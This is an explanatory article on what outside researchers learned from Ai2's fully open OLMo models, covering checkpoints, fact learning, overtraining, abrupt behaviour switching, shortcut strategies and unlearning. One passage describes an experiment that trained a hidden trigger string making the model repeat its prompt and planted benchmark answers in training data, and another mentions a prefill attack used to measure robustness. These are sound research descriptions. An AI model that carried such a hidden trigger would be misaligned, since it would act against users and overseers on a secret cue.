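# What scientists outside Ai2 have learned from its fully open OLMo models

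## What Ai2 releases, and what it claims openness makes possible

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT have one at their core. Some companies keep their models private. Others let anyone download the finished model but disclose little about how they made it. Ai2 publishes the finished models together with the training text, the training code and copies of each model saved along the way. It says that this openness makes a science of language models possible. Since the first release in February 2024, researchers with no connection to Ai2 have used OLMo to study how models learn, what they memorize, whether anyone can remove knowledge from them, and which training examples cause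 which behavior. (Ai2 wrote the name "OLMo" for the first two generations and "Olmo" from the third on.)

### Making a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which start out random. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. In each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. In the first OLMo models, a batch held about four million tokens, and the main 7B model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or nearly 600,000 steps.

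A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one of those steps. Developers save checkpoints so they don't lose weeks of work if training crashes. Researchers can give each checkpoint in a series the same test to see when an ability appears, or restart training from one of them with something changed.

Training runs in stages. The first, pretraining, uses text mostly from the web and took 90 to 95 percent of the computation for OLMo 2, according to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Mid-training takes up the rest. The developers switch to a smaller and better selection of data, which for OLMo 2 meant high-quality web pages, academic papers, an encyclopedia and many synthetic math problems, while they reduce the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters toward zero. Ai2 ran this stage several times with the data in different orders and averaged the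 resulting parameters. For Olmo 3, Ai2 added a further stage on long documents so that the model could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers with one marked as better. Ai2 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, many of which have answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Ai2 post-trained the Olmo 3 base model into three lines: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which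 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### What a fully open release adds

Anyone can download the finished parameters of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A researcher can then run the model on any input, examine its internal computations, and train it further. The developer may still withhold everything from earlier in the model's development.

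A fully open model is released with its training data, its code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With the data, a researcher can check whether a sentence the model produced was in its training text, how often a given fact appeared there, or whether test questions had leaked in. The code shows how the developers filtered the text and set up the run. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) write in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* that, for the first OLMo models, outsiders can also reconstruct the order of the data and the exact contents of every batch. A researcher can therefore determine what text a model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next.

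*Represented but misread* (November 2026) compares six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, it compares the models only before and after post-training. The researchers included OLMo and Apertus, a Swiss family, because their training data are known and their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. With those checkpoints, the researchers could follow the change step by step.

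Others had worked this way before Ai2. The best-known earlier suite for such research is Pythia, a set of models in several sizes with a common recipe, public data and checkpoints, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. Groeneveld and colleagues named Pythia and another model, BLOOM, as the most open of OLMo's predecessors, and acknowledged that a project called LLM360 had similar goals. They argued for a new model on the grounds of quality. On eight standard tests, the 6.9B Pythia model averaged 63.0, OLMo-7B 69.3 and Meta's Llama 2 of the same size 70.5. Findings about a weak model may not carry over to the strong ones that people use, so a fully open model close to Llama was worth having even with Pythia available.

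### The releases so far

| Release | Date | Sizes | Training text per model | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1B; four variants of 7B | At least 2 trillion tokens | Hundreds |
| OLMo 2 | From November 2024 | 7B, 13B, 32B; a 1B model last | 4.05 to 6.6 trillion tokens (7B to 32B) | Thousands |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7B, 32B | Up to about 6 trillion tokens | All intermediate ones |
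| Olmicro | November 30, 2026 | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion tokens | 1,707 |

The first release came with Dolma, a corpus of about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents, roughly four-fifths of it web pages. The four 7B variants differ in architecture, optimizer and training hardware. Ai2 released the code and weights under a license that permits almost any use, and also published the training logs.

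Ai2 released thousands of checkpoints with OLMo 2, up from hundreds. Its *OLMo* code repository lists one for at least every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 later published extra checkpoints from early in the 1B model's training. The spacing matters because outsiders cannot examine what happens between checkpoints.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025, and updated its *Olmo 3* announcement on December 12 to add stronger versions called Olmo 3.1. Ai2 calls the release the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software that went into the models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data mixes, the tokens the models trained on, from the larger pools Ai2 drew them from, which include nine trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining. Both are public, as is Dolci, the collection of post-training data. The release is detailed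 enough that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn language, follows Olmo 3 from step 0 of pretraining to step 1,413,814 and then through the two later stages of base training.

Few outsiders could produce such a record themselves. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end Nvidia chips, which they price at $2.75 million. That figure excludes the cost of research ideas left out of the final recipe.

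According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers had asked for small open models that they could study on modest hardware, and Pythia had become outdated. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The five Olmicro models share one recipe and one architecture, a hybrid that Ai2 had tried in March 2026 in Olmo Hybrid. Most layers in this architecture process text in sequence and carry forward a compact memory, while a fifth use the attention mechanism of ordinary language models. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, except in the long-document stage of the four smaller models, where it saved one every 5,000. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, so a university group could repeat the run with a change of its own. A trend line through the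 four smaller models also predicts the largest model's benchmark score to within 0.3 points, which is some reason to think that results from the smaller models apply to larger ones, at least within this range of sizes.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In the 2024 paper, Groeneveld and colleagues wrote that "full access to open language models for the research community is critical" to studying the models' strengths, weaknesses, biases and risks. They especially hoped for work on questions that were then poorly understood, such as how pretraining data relate to a model's abilities and how design choices affect training.

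Ai2 is making two claims here, and they need different evidence. The weak claim is that outsiders can do research on open models that they could not do on closed ones. The strong claim is that outsiders need the data, code and checkpoints as well as the weights. Walsh and colleagues stated the strong claim plainly a year later, writing that open weights on their own are "not sufficient to support diverse forms of research". The distinction matters in practice because companies such as Meta and Alibaba already give away weights, often of better models. If weights were enough, there would be little scientific reason for Ai2's more laborious kind of release.

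The best evidence for the weak claim comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight popular families of open-weight models and reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention them. They found 258 cases in which researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. These cases came from 242 papers, because some papers were counted under more than one family. For comparison, they also read 137 papers whose authors had used closed models.

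They sorted the researchers' uses of models into eight kinds. Five require the weights: continuing a model's pretraining on new text, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly require the weights, because companies that sell access to closed models allow only limited versions of them. The eighth is prompting, or giving the model an input and looking at the output, which is almost all that researchers with closed models did.

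The weak claim is therefore well supported. This study does not test the strong claim, because Miller and colleagues chose eight model families that include neither OLMo nor Pythia: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. The center also placed the effect of open data and documentation outside its scope. That more than 200 papers needed only the weights does not count against Ai2, because a scientist who needed Llama 3's training data could not have written the paper and so could not have appeared in the sample.

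A second yardstick speaks to the strong claim more directly. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, asked in March 2026 which conclusions a scientist can safely draw with which kind of access. They see three problems with closed models. The company can change or withdraw the model, so a result may not hold a few months later; on one test of recognizing prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. The product wraps the model in hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so nobody outside can tell which part produced the behavior. And users get only text back, without the probabilities behind it or the model's internal states. Their verdicts for six scientific goals are these:

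| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behavior | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

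Michaelov and colleagues note that work marked "sometimes" may also need the training data or the training code. They write elsewhere that studying how training data shape behavior often takes some combination of the data, the checkpoints and the gradients, which are the adjustments that training computes at each step. They also qualify the easier rows, because a model's test score means little if the questions were in its training text, and an outsider who has only the weights often cannot find out whether they were.

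This is an argument about method, not backed by a count of studies, and one of its authors works at EleutherAI, which made Pythia. Even so, it narrows Ai2's strong claim to a more plausible one. Weights are enough for a good deal of research on language models, but they fall short when researchers try to explain where a behavior came from. A fully open model has to prove its worth in that kind of research.

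### Testing the strong claim on published work

Ai2 has collected accounts of research that its models made possible, and linked to four of them in a post on November 30, 2026. These are useful leads, but Ai2 chose them, and institutes don't advertise studies that would have worked just as well with another organization's model, such as Llama.

A fairer test uses studies from outside Ai2, meaning that none of the authors had an Ai2 affiliation when they wrote the paper. Many people work at both Ai2 and the University of Washington, so a university address alone doesn't show that an author was independent of Ai2. Three questions apply to each study: what did the researchers find, which of the released materials did they depend on, and would downloadable weights alone have been enough?

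Readers can usually answer the first two questions from the paper itself. The third requires judgment about an experiment that nobody ran. The weights were enough if the researchers could have done the same work on a Llama or Qwen model and reached the same conclusion with the same confidence. They were not enough if the method needs a checkpoint from the middle of training or a search through the actual training text. Some studies fall in between because the researchers used the data only to check a result they had already obtained from the weights. Other studies could have used Pythia or Apertus just as well as OLMo. These still support the case for full openness, but they don't show an advantage specific to Ai2's models.

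There seems to be no sound count of the research that uses OLMo. Ai2 reports 50 million downloads since spring 2024 from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but that figure covers all of Ai2's models and datasets, including those for robots, and downloads do not measure published research. Individual studies can therefore show that the strong claim is true of some research, but not what share.

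### The supply of models in 2026

This research depends on somebody continuing to build fully open models, and 2026 was an unsettled year for Ai2. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced on March 12 that he was leaving. Later that month the Seattle news site GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the OLMo project, and two other senior figures. By May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including "the core" of the OLMo effort. Pete Walsh, Luca Soldaini, Dirk Groeneveld and Kyle Lo, the first four names on the OLMo 2 paper, were among them. Ai2 referred to "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged.

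Money was part of the reason. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had provided for. The fund has stopped giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and asks for proposals instead. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire they expected the fund to favor practical applications over open foundation models, though they also said all of Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded. A spokesperson for the fund said its strategies were still under development.

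But Ai2 still has a large public project to build open models for science over five years. In August 2025 the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded Ai2 $75 million for it, and the chipmaker Nvidia contributed $77 million (Ai2, 2025). Noah Smith, who leads the project, has stayed. The project's computing cluster near Austin, Texas, came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) introduces Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team who had left and come back, as the team's research lead.

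Hosting is a less obvious constraint. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a thousand take up 14 terabytes, not counting the training data. Ai2 (2026) reported that in August Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) and lifted the usual limits on download speed. These changes may matter more than any new model to a researcher who wants every checkpoint of a run.

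In the autumn Ai2 showed signs of moving in both directions. Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. This is the applied work that Ai2's main funder is said to prefer. At the end of the month Ai2 began a week of four open releases. On Monday it released Olmicro, a set of models designed for studying how models learn, and on Tuesday DR Tulu 2, a 4B model that does research on the web. The largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model.

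## What checkpoints showed about how models learn

A finished model reveals little about how its training went. Testing a series of checkpoints shows when a change happened, and resuming training from one of them with altered data can show what caused it. Outside researchers have done both with OLMo. Two groups have also retrained the 1B OLMo 2 model from scratch, one of them for only 1,000 steps.

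### How a model picks up a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. Because the model might already have been trained on real facts, the researchers had GPT-4 write passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. They loaded OLMo checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training on Ai2's data with the invented passages inserted. In one version of the experiment, they inserted each passage ten times in the same words, 100 training steps apart. In another they inserted ten paraphrases, and in a third they inserted the passage only once.

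After each step, the researchers gave the model sentences that stopped just before a key phrase and recorded the log probability it assigned to that phrase. Some of the 1,800 test sentences repeated a passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

The probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then sank as training continued on other text. Repeated exposures still added up, because the model lost only part of each gain before the next one. Chang and colleagues measured the forgetting as the share of the total gain that remained some time after the last exposure:

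share retained = (value now − value before the first exposure) ÷ (peak value after the last exposure − value before the first exposure)

Each value here is a log-probability. The share retained fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, so each doubling of that time lowered it by about the same amount. The model forgot passages repeated word for word faster than passages it had seen paraphrased. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the slopes for word-for-word recall were 0.25 for repeated passages and 0.21 for paraphrased ones. This difference may partly explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models.

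A model may never learn a fact, however long training lasts, if the fact appears so rarely that everything the model gains from one appearance is lost before the next. Chang and colleagues propose that this explains why language models learn so little about obscure subjects. It remains a hypothesis, because they estimated the minimum frequency from invented facts and expect it to differ for real ones.

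They also found that the 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but that a checkpoint late in training gained no more than an early one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls as training proceeds and could have hidden an improvement, so the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate. They still found no significant improvement. The late checkpoint had also seemed to forget repeated passages more slowly, but that difference vanished at equal learning rates.

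The researchers write that they chose OLMo for this study because Ai2 had published the checkpoints, the order of the training data and the optimizer states, which are the running averages of past adjustments that the training program uses to compute the next one. They could have trained invented facts into a finished Llama model, but that would show how a finished model takes in new text, not how pretraining works at different stages.

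### Later checkpoints are not always better

Developers normally post-train the last checkpoint of a run, assuming that more pretraining gives a better starting point. Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) by fine-tuning OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Pretraining past 2.5 trillion tokens made the fine-tuned model do worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. They saw a decline past the same point when they fine-tuned the model to handle images as well as text. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning destroys more of what the model had learned.

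They did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, whose checkpoints they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, and they left open whether it would appear later. The two models are hard to compare on this point because the 1B model had been trained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter at 2.5 trillion tokens, while the 7B model had been trained on a little over 400 at 3 trillion.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, provide a partial check on the claim that too much pretraining can do harm, using more than 100 models they trained themselves instead of existing checkpoints. Their 1B models went through general pretraining, extra pretraining on mathematics, and then post-training. When the researchers doubled the general pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens, several scores on reasoning tasks outside mathematics fell slightly. After reinforcement learning, for example, the share of those problems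 that the model solved at least once in sixteen tries fell from 64.9 to 62.6 percent. These results support the claim, but the decline began after about 160 tokens per parameter, far earlier than in OLMo-1B, so the two studies do not point to a common threshold.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that Olmo 3 changed much more abruptly, and in both directions. One test used familiar collections of film reviews and other short texts, with the labels flipped. The prompt contains dozens of examples in which a favorable review is labeled "negative" and a hostile one "positive", followed by a new review. A model that relies on what it memorized in pretraining will call a favorable review positive, while one that learns the task from the prompt will call it negative. Across successive checkpoints, Olmo 3 switched repeatedly between the two behaviors.

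The clearest numbers come from a similar test with arithmetic. The examples in the prompt are correct sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and the last question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of the correct 8. The 32B model got 81 percent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout training, so someone following only the usual benchmarks would have missed the drop and recovery.

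Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and tested whether it was an artifact. It remained when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers, so it does not come from a harsh scoring rule. A single further training step barely changed the behavior. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers suspect that simple ways of solving a task compete with general ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training influence which prevails. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they resumed training the 32B model on data that had accompanied good or bad behavior in the original run. With each selection, the model settled into the matching behavior, while with randomly chosen data it kept switching.

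To test whether this matters for finished assistants, the researchers picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their prompting tests, which take little compute, and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. They then gave both the same post-training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 percent. After general post-training with a little safety data, the earlier one scored 53 percent and the later one 21 percent on resistance to an attack in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Because the researchers had chosen it using the prompting tests, these scores are a fair trial of the method, though they cover only a few checkpoints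 from one model.

Wen and colleagues repeated all the prompting tests on the 8B and 70B versions of Apertus, the fully open Swiss models, and found the same switching. The result is more believable because it isn't specific to Ai2's recipe. Researchers could therefore have found the switching without OLMo, but not from finished weights alone, because the evidence is the difference between neighboring checkpoints.

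### From shortcuts to the right answer

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied this with questions such as which of two countries, France or Brazil, is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's pretraining data. By asking each question in both orders, the researchers could distinguish three strategies:

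| What the model goes by | Answer for "France and Brazil" | Answer for "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| The more frequent name | France | France |
| The first name in the question | France | Brazil |
| The actual areas | Brazil | Brazil |

At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from three factors: how often each name had appeared in training so far, the order of the names, and the true values. They then left out each factor in turn. The more the predictions worsened, the more the language model had relied on the missing factor.

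The researchers first trained their own small models, with 163 million parameters, on OLMo 2 data mixed with some made-up comparison sentences. When these sentences made up 0.1 percent of the text, the models first favored frequent names, then a position in the question, and finally the right answer. With 0.01 percent or none, the models never stopped favoring a position. With 1 percent, they went straight from favoring frequent names to choosing the right answer. The researchers also selected natural text in which every country appeared about equally often, and the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. Because they had changed the data themselves, they could say that the uneven frequencies caused the shortcut, though selecting text by country also changes what the text is about.

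Chan and colleagues then examined 26 checkpoints of each of the four OLMo 2 sizes to see whether the large models had gone through the same phases. All four started with frequency and moved on to position. The 32B model began to compare the actual areas after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion, but the 1B and 7B models never did. The 7B model answered 65.1 percent of the questions correctly at its first checkpoint and 64.7 percent at its last, so those scores alone would not have revealed that its main strategy had changed in between. Going by frequency works better than chance because countries that people write about more also tend to be larger.

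The researchers extended the test of the 32B model to nine kinds of comparison, including people's birth years and films' earnings, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest influence on the model's answers in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was not simply showing early signs of knowledge.

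But the OLMo 2 models had already trained on 3 to 9 billion tokens by the first public checkpoint, so the frequency phase might have peaked earlier. Chan and colleagues used Ai2's recipe to retrain the 1B model from scratch for 1,000 steps. In seven of the nine comparisons, frequency was already the main influence at step 200.

This study used nearly everything Ai2 releases. The researchers needed the checkpoints to see the phases, the data in its original order to count how often each name had appeared by a given step, and the training recipe to fill in the beginning of training. Yanai Elazar, one of the four authors, had also worked on the first OLMo paper but was at Bar-Ilan University by the time of this study.

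### Ten experiments in one training run

The most direct way to learn how training data affect a model is to change the data and retrain the model, but this is usually too expensive for a university group. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the cost by combining ten experiments in a single training run. They trained the 1B OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8 percent of them.

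Five experiments tried to reproduce earlier findings, including one of Bordt's own, and all five succeeded. In one, the researchers planted the answers to benchmark questions in the training text. Four copies of an answer raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In another, they taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever a certain string of symbols appeared. They also removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model could recite, and the new model still completed 74.4 percent of them. Many passages the original model could recite were software licenses and other boilerplate, so near-copies probably remained in the data.

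Three experiments were new. In the first, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested a way of marking training data so that its use can be detected later. In the second, they found that adding synthetic math problems (0.09 percent of the data) greatly improved the model's results on such problems. The third built on the work of Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on four texts that Chang's group had invented, and inserted more or fewer paraphrases of them depending on the results. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about these texts correctly. The paraphrases of each text made up roughly 0.003 percent of the training data. The remaining two experiments placed material in the data for later research, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results from them.

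Combining experiments is only useful if they don't interfere with one another. To test this, the researchers trained a released checkpoint for 100 steps on a high concentration of data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant effects. The test can detect interference. When they trained the model on the answers to one science benchmark, its score on a related one rose by 6.2 points. They could not test the removal of memorized passages this way, because that experiment requires keeping text out throughout training.

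The experiments had little effect on the model as a whole. It correctly answered 55.15 percent of a set of benchmark questions that the experiments hadn't touched, compared with 55.51 percent for the unmodified model. The comparison took little compute because Ai2 had already trained the unmodified model. Bordt and Pawelczyk started from the same random parameters and used the same batches in the same order, apart from their changes. They only had to train the original for its last 10,000 steps, so that its learning rate fell to zero in the same way as their model's.

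Training the modified 1B model took 15 days on one machine with eight H100 chips. That would cost a little under $6,000 at about $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Ai2's cost estimate for the 32B Olmo 3 model. The researchers would have had to pay for the control run as well if they had not had Ai2's data, code and starting parameters. They could not have done the study with weights alone.

### How far to trust a checkpoint

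Bordt and Pawelczyk let the learning rate of their control model fall to zero so that its parameters would settle. Early in training, large adjustments quickly improve a model's predictions but also keep its parameters jumping around from batch to batch. Smaller adjustments toward the end of a run let the parameters settle. A model trained to completion has therefore settled, unlike a checkpoint taken from the middle of a longer run after the same number of tokens.

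Qi and colleagues trained models to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion. On standard tests of the base models, the 40-billion checkpoint was 0.3 points behind the model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the checkpoint solved 9.4 percent of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark at least once in sixteen tries, while the completed model solved 18.0 percent. A checkpoint can therefore score almost as well as a finished model on standard tests and still be a much worse starting point for post-training.

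Qi and colleagues cite the work of Springer and colleagues as an example of research this problem could affect. But the bias should favor the later OLMo-1B checkpoints, whose learning rate had fallen further, and those checkpoints did worse. Unless a low learning rate has some other effect after trillions of tokens, the schedule more likely hid part of the decline than caused it.

In the Olmo 3 study, the learning rate must be nearly the same at checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, so it does not explain why one fails where its neighbors succeed. It might still explain why the model changes so much between checkpoints. The result from averaging checkpoints suggests that lowering the learning rate would reduce the switching without ending it. A more direct test would be to continue training from several neighboring checkpoints while lowering the learning rate to zero, and see whether the finished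 models still differ.

For the country comparisons, the schedule mostly affects the timing. The 13B and 32B models might have shown the right strategy sooner in shorter, completed runs, and the finding that the two smaller models failed covers only the main stage of pretraining. The order of the phases is less in doubt, because a general lag would not make a model prefer frequent names first and positions later.

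Ai2 has usually trained each model size only once, which further limits these findings. Wen and colleagues found a collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens, but nobody knows whether a second run with different random starting parameters would collapse there too. Chan and colleagues trained each of their small models three times, but their margins of error for OLMo 2 reflect three wordings of the question, not three training runs. Work by van der Wal and colleagues on fifty pretraining runs is somewhat reassuring. Bordt and Pawelczyk read it as evidence that the starting parameters and the order of the data make surprisingly little difference. That may be true of overall performance without being true of exactly when an abrupt change happens.

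Ai2 published extra checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B's early training from a repeat of the run that is not identical to the original. They are good evidence of what this recipe tends to do in its first steps, but they do not record what happened to the model that Ai2 released.

Observing checkpoints also cannot establish what causes a pattern. Chan and colleagues showed that word frequencies produce the first shortcut in models of 163 million parameters, but they acknowledge that in OLMo 2 they have only observed a matching pattern. To prove the cause in OLMo 2, someone would have to change the training data and train the model again. The smallest OLMo 2 model that learned to compare countries has 13 billion parameters, and Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that even a model with 7 billion, trained in proportion to theirs, would take several weeks on 16 machines like the one they used.

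## Whether models can be made to forget what they memorized

A developer may need a finished model to forget something, perhaps because a person asks for private data to be erased or a publisher objects that the model reproduces a book. Retraining the model without the material for every request would cost too much. Unlearning means changing the finished model so that it loses the chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers also use it to check claims about which training examples caused a behavior. Unlearning is hard to verify because a model that stops giving an answer may still have the information in its parameters.

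### Common facts are harder to remove

Chang and colleagues had found that repeated exposures to a fact add up during pretraining. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, asked whether facts that appear often are also harder to remove afterward. The methods they tested all adjust the model's parameters to reduce a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make smaller:

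total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the material it should lose, and the retain loss, weighted by α, falls as the model gets better at predicting material it should keep. The simplest forget loss gives a method called gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters at each step to make the correct answer less probable. Nothing limits how far this can go, so without a retain loss the model can end up producing nonsense. The researchers also tried SimNPO, a method related to DPO that uses only unwanted answers, and refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

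The researchers first ran a controlled test. They trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, and made the biographies of one group of people ten times as common as the rest. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, from which the models learned how to answer questions. The models got about 80 percent of answers right for the other half, who appeared in the training data only in biographies.

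The researchers then made the models unlearn one kind of fact at a time, such as people's employers, using only question-answer pairs. In the 20M model, gradient ascent pushed the score on these questions below 20 percent, both for people who appeared often in the training data and for those who appeared rarely. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, it scored about 20 points higher on the employers of people who appeared often. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models. Because the researchers had set how often each person appeared, they could attribute the difference to frequency.

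To repeat the test on a real model, they needed to know how often each fact appeared in its training data. They chose a fine-tuned version of OLMo-7B and three sets of facts: country capitals, book authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they used infini-gram to count how often the two names occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. Infini-gram is a search tool that indexes a corpus in advance, so it can count a phrase without reading through trillions of tokens.

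They sorted each set into three equal groups by count and tried to remove up to 100 facts from either the rarest or the most common group. The median count in the common group was about 360 times that in the rare group for capitals, 170 times for books and 820 times for the Wikipedia facts. The gap between individual facts could be smaller. The highest count in the rare group of capitals, 44,341 for Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, is about a fourteenth of the lowest count in the common group.

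China and Beijing occur together about 28 million times, more than any other pair, so they belong to the common group. During unlearning by gradient ascent, the researchers give the model the question "What is the capital of China?" and lower the probability of "Beijing". They also train the model in the normal way on pairs from the middle group, such as Slovakia and Bratislava, and on the wording of the questions. They then ask for China's capital in different words and compare the model's reply with "Beijing". In a second test, they give the model ten solved true-or-false exercises, followed by the question with the answer "Beijing", and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

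Krishnan and colleagues report results for whole groups of facts, mostly as graphs. For equal damage to the model's other abilities, its written answers usually worsened less for common facts than for rare ones. Where written answers about common facts got much worse, the true-or-false score stayed at 99 percent or more of its starting level, so the model still rated answers as true after it had stopped producing them. The researchers write that scores for rare facts fell further on both tests in all their experiments. They are more cautious in the captions to their graphs for books, where the groups were closest in frequency, and never claim there that the effect appeared on both tests at once.

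The two kinds of test also gave different results for side effects. The unlearned models got worse at writing answers to unrelated questions, but their scores on multiple-choice tests that compare probabilities hardly changed. A developer who checked only written answers might therefore conclude that the model had lost both the target facts and some general ability, while checking only probabilities would suggest little loss of either.

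The researchers did not count the model's fine-tuning data, because Dolma is so much larger. That hardly matters for Beijing, but the median rare book and its author occur together only 124 times in Dolma, so a few fine-tuning examples might make a difference. The counts can also be too high, because two names can occur close together in a text that does not state the fact, or too low, because an exact search misses alternative spellings. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which also used infini-gram on this version of Dolma, treats its counts as lower bounds.

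In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), Krishnan calls such studies "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. The OLMo experiment needed the training corpus as well as the finished model's weights, but it used no checkpoints from pretraining. A researcher could have unlearned facts from Llama instead and used Dolma to estimate their frequency, because the ranking of capitals by frequency would probably be similar in any large collection of web text. However, the researcher would have had less confidence in the result, especially for obscure books.

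### Removing recitation without a list of passages

Krishnan and colleagues chose which facts to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues instead looked for a general sign of memorization in the parameters, so that they could suppress recitation without listing every memorized passage. The four researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and ran their experiments on OLMo 2.

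Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. Slightly changing a trained model's parameters usually makes its predictions worse, which raises the loss. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises, and it depends on the direction of the change, meaning the combination of parameters that are changed together.

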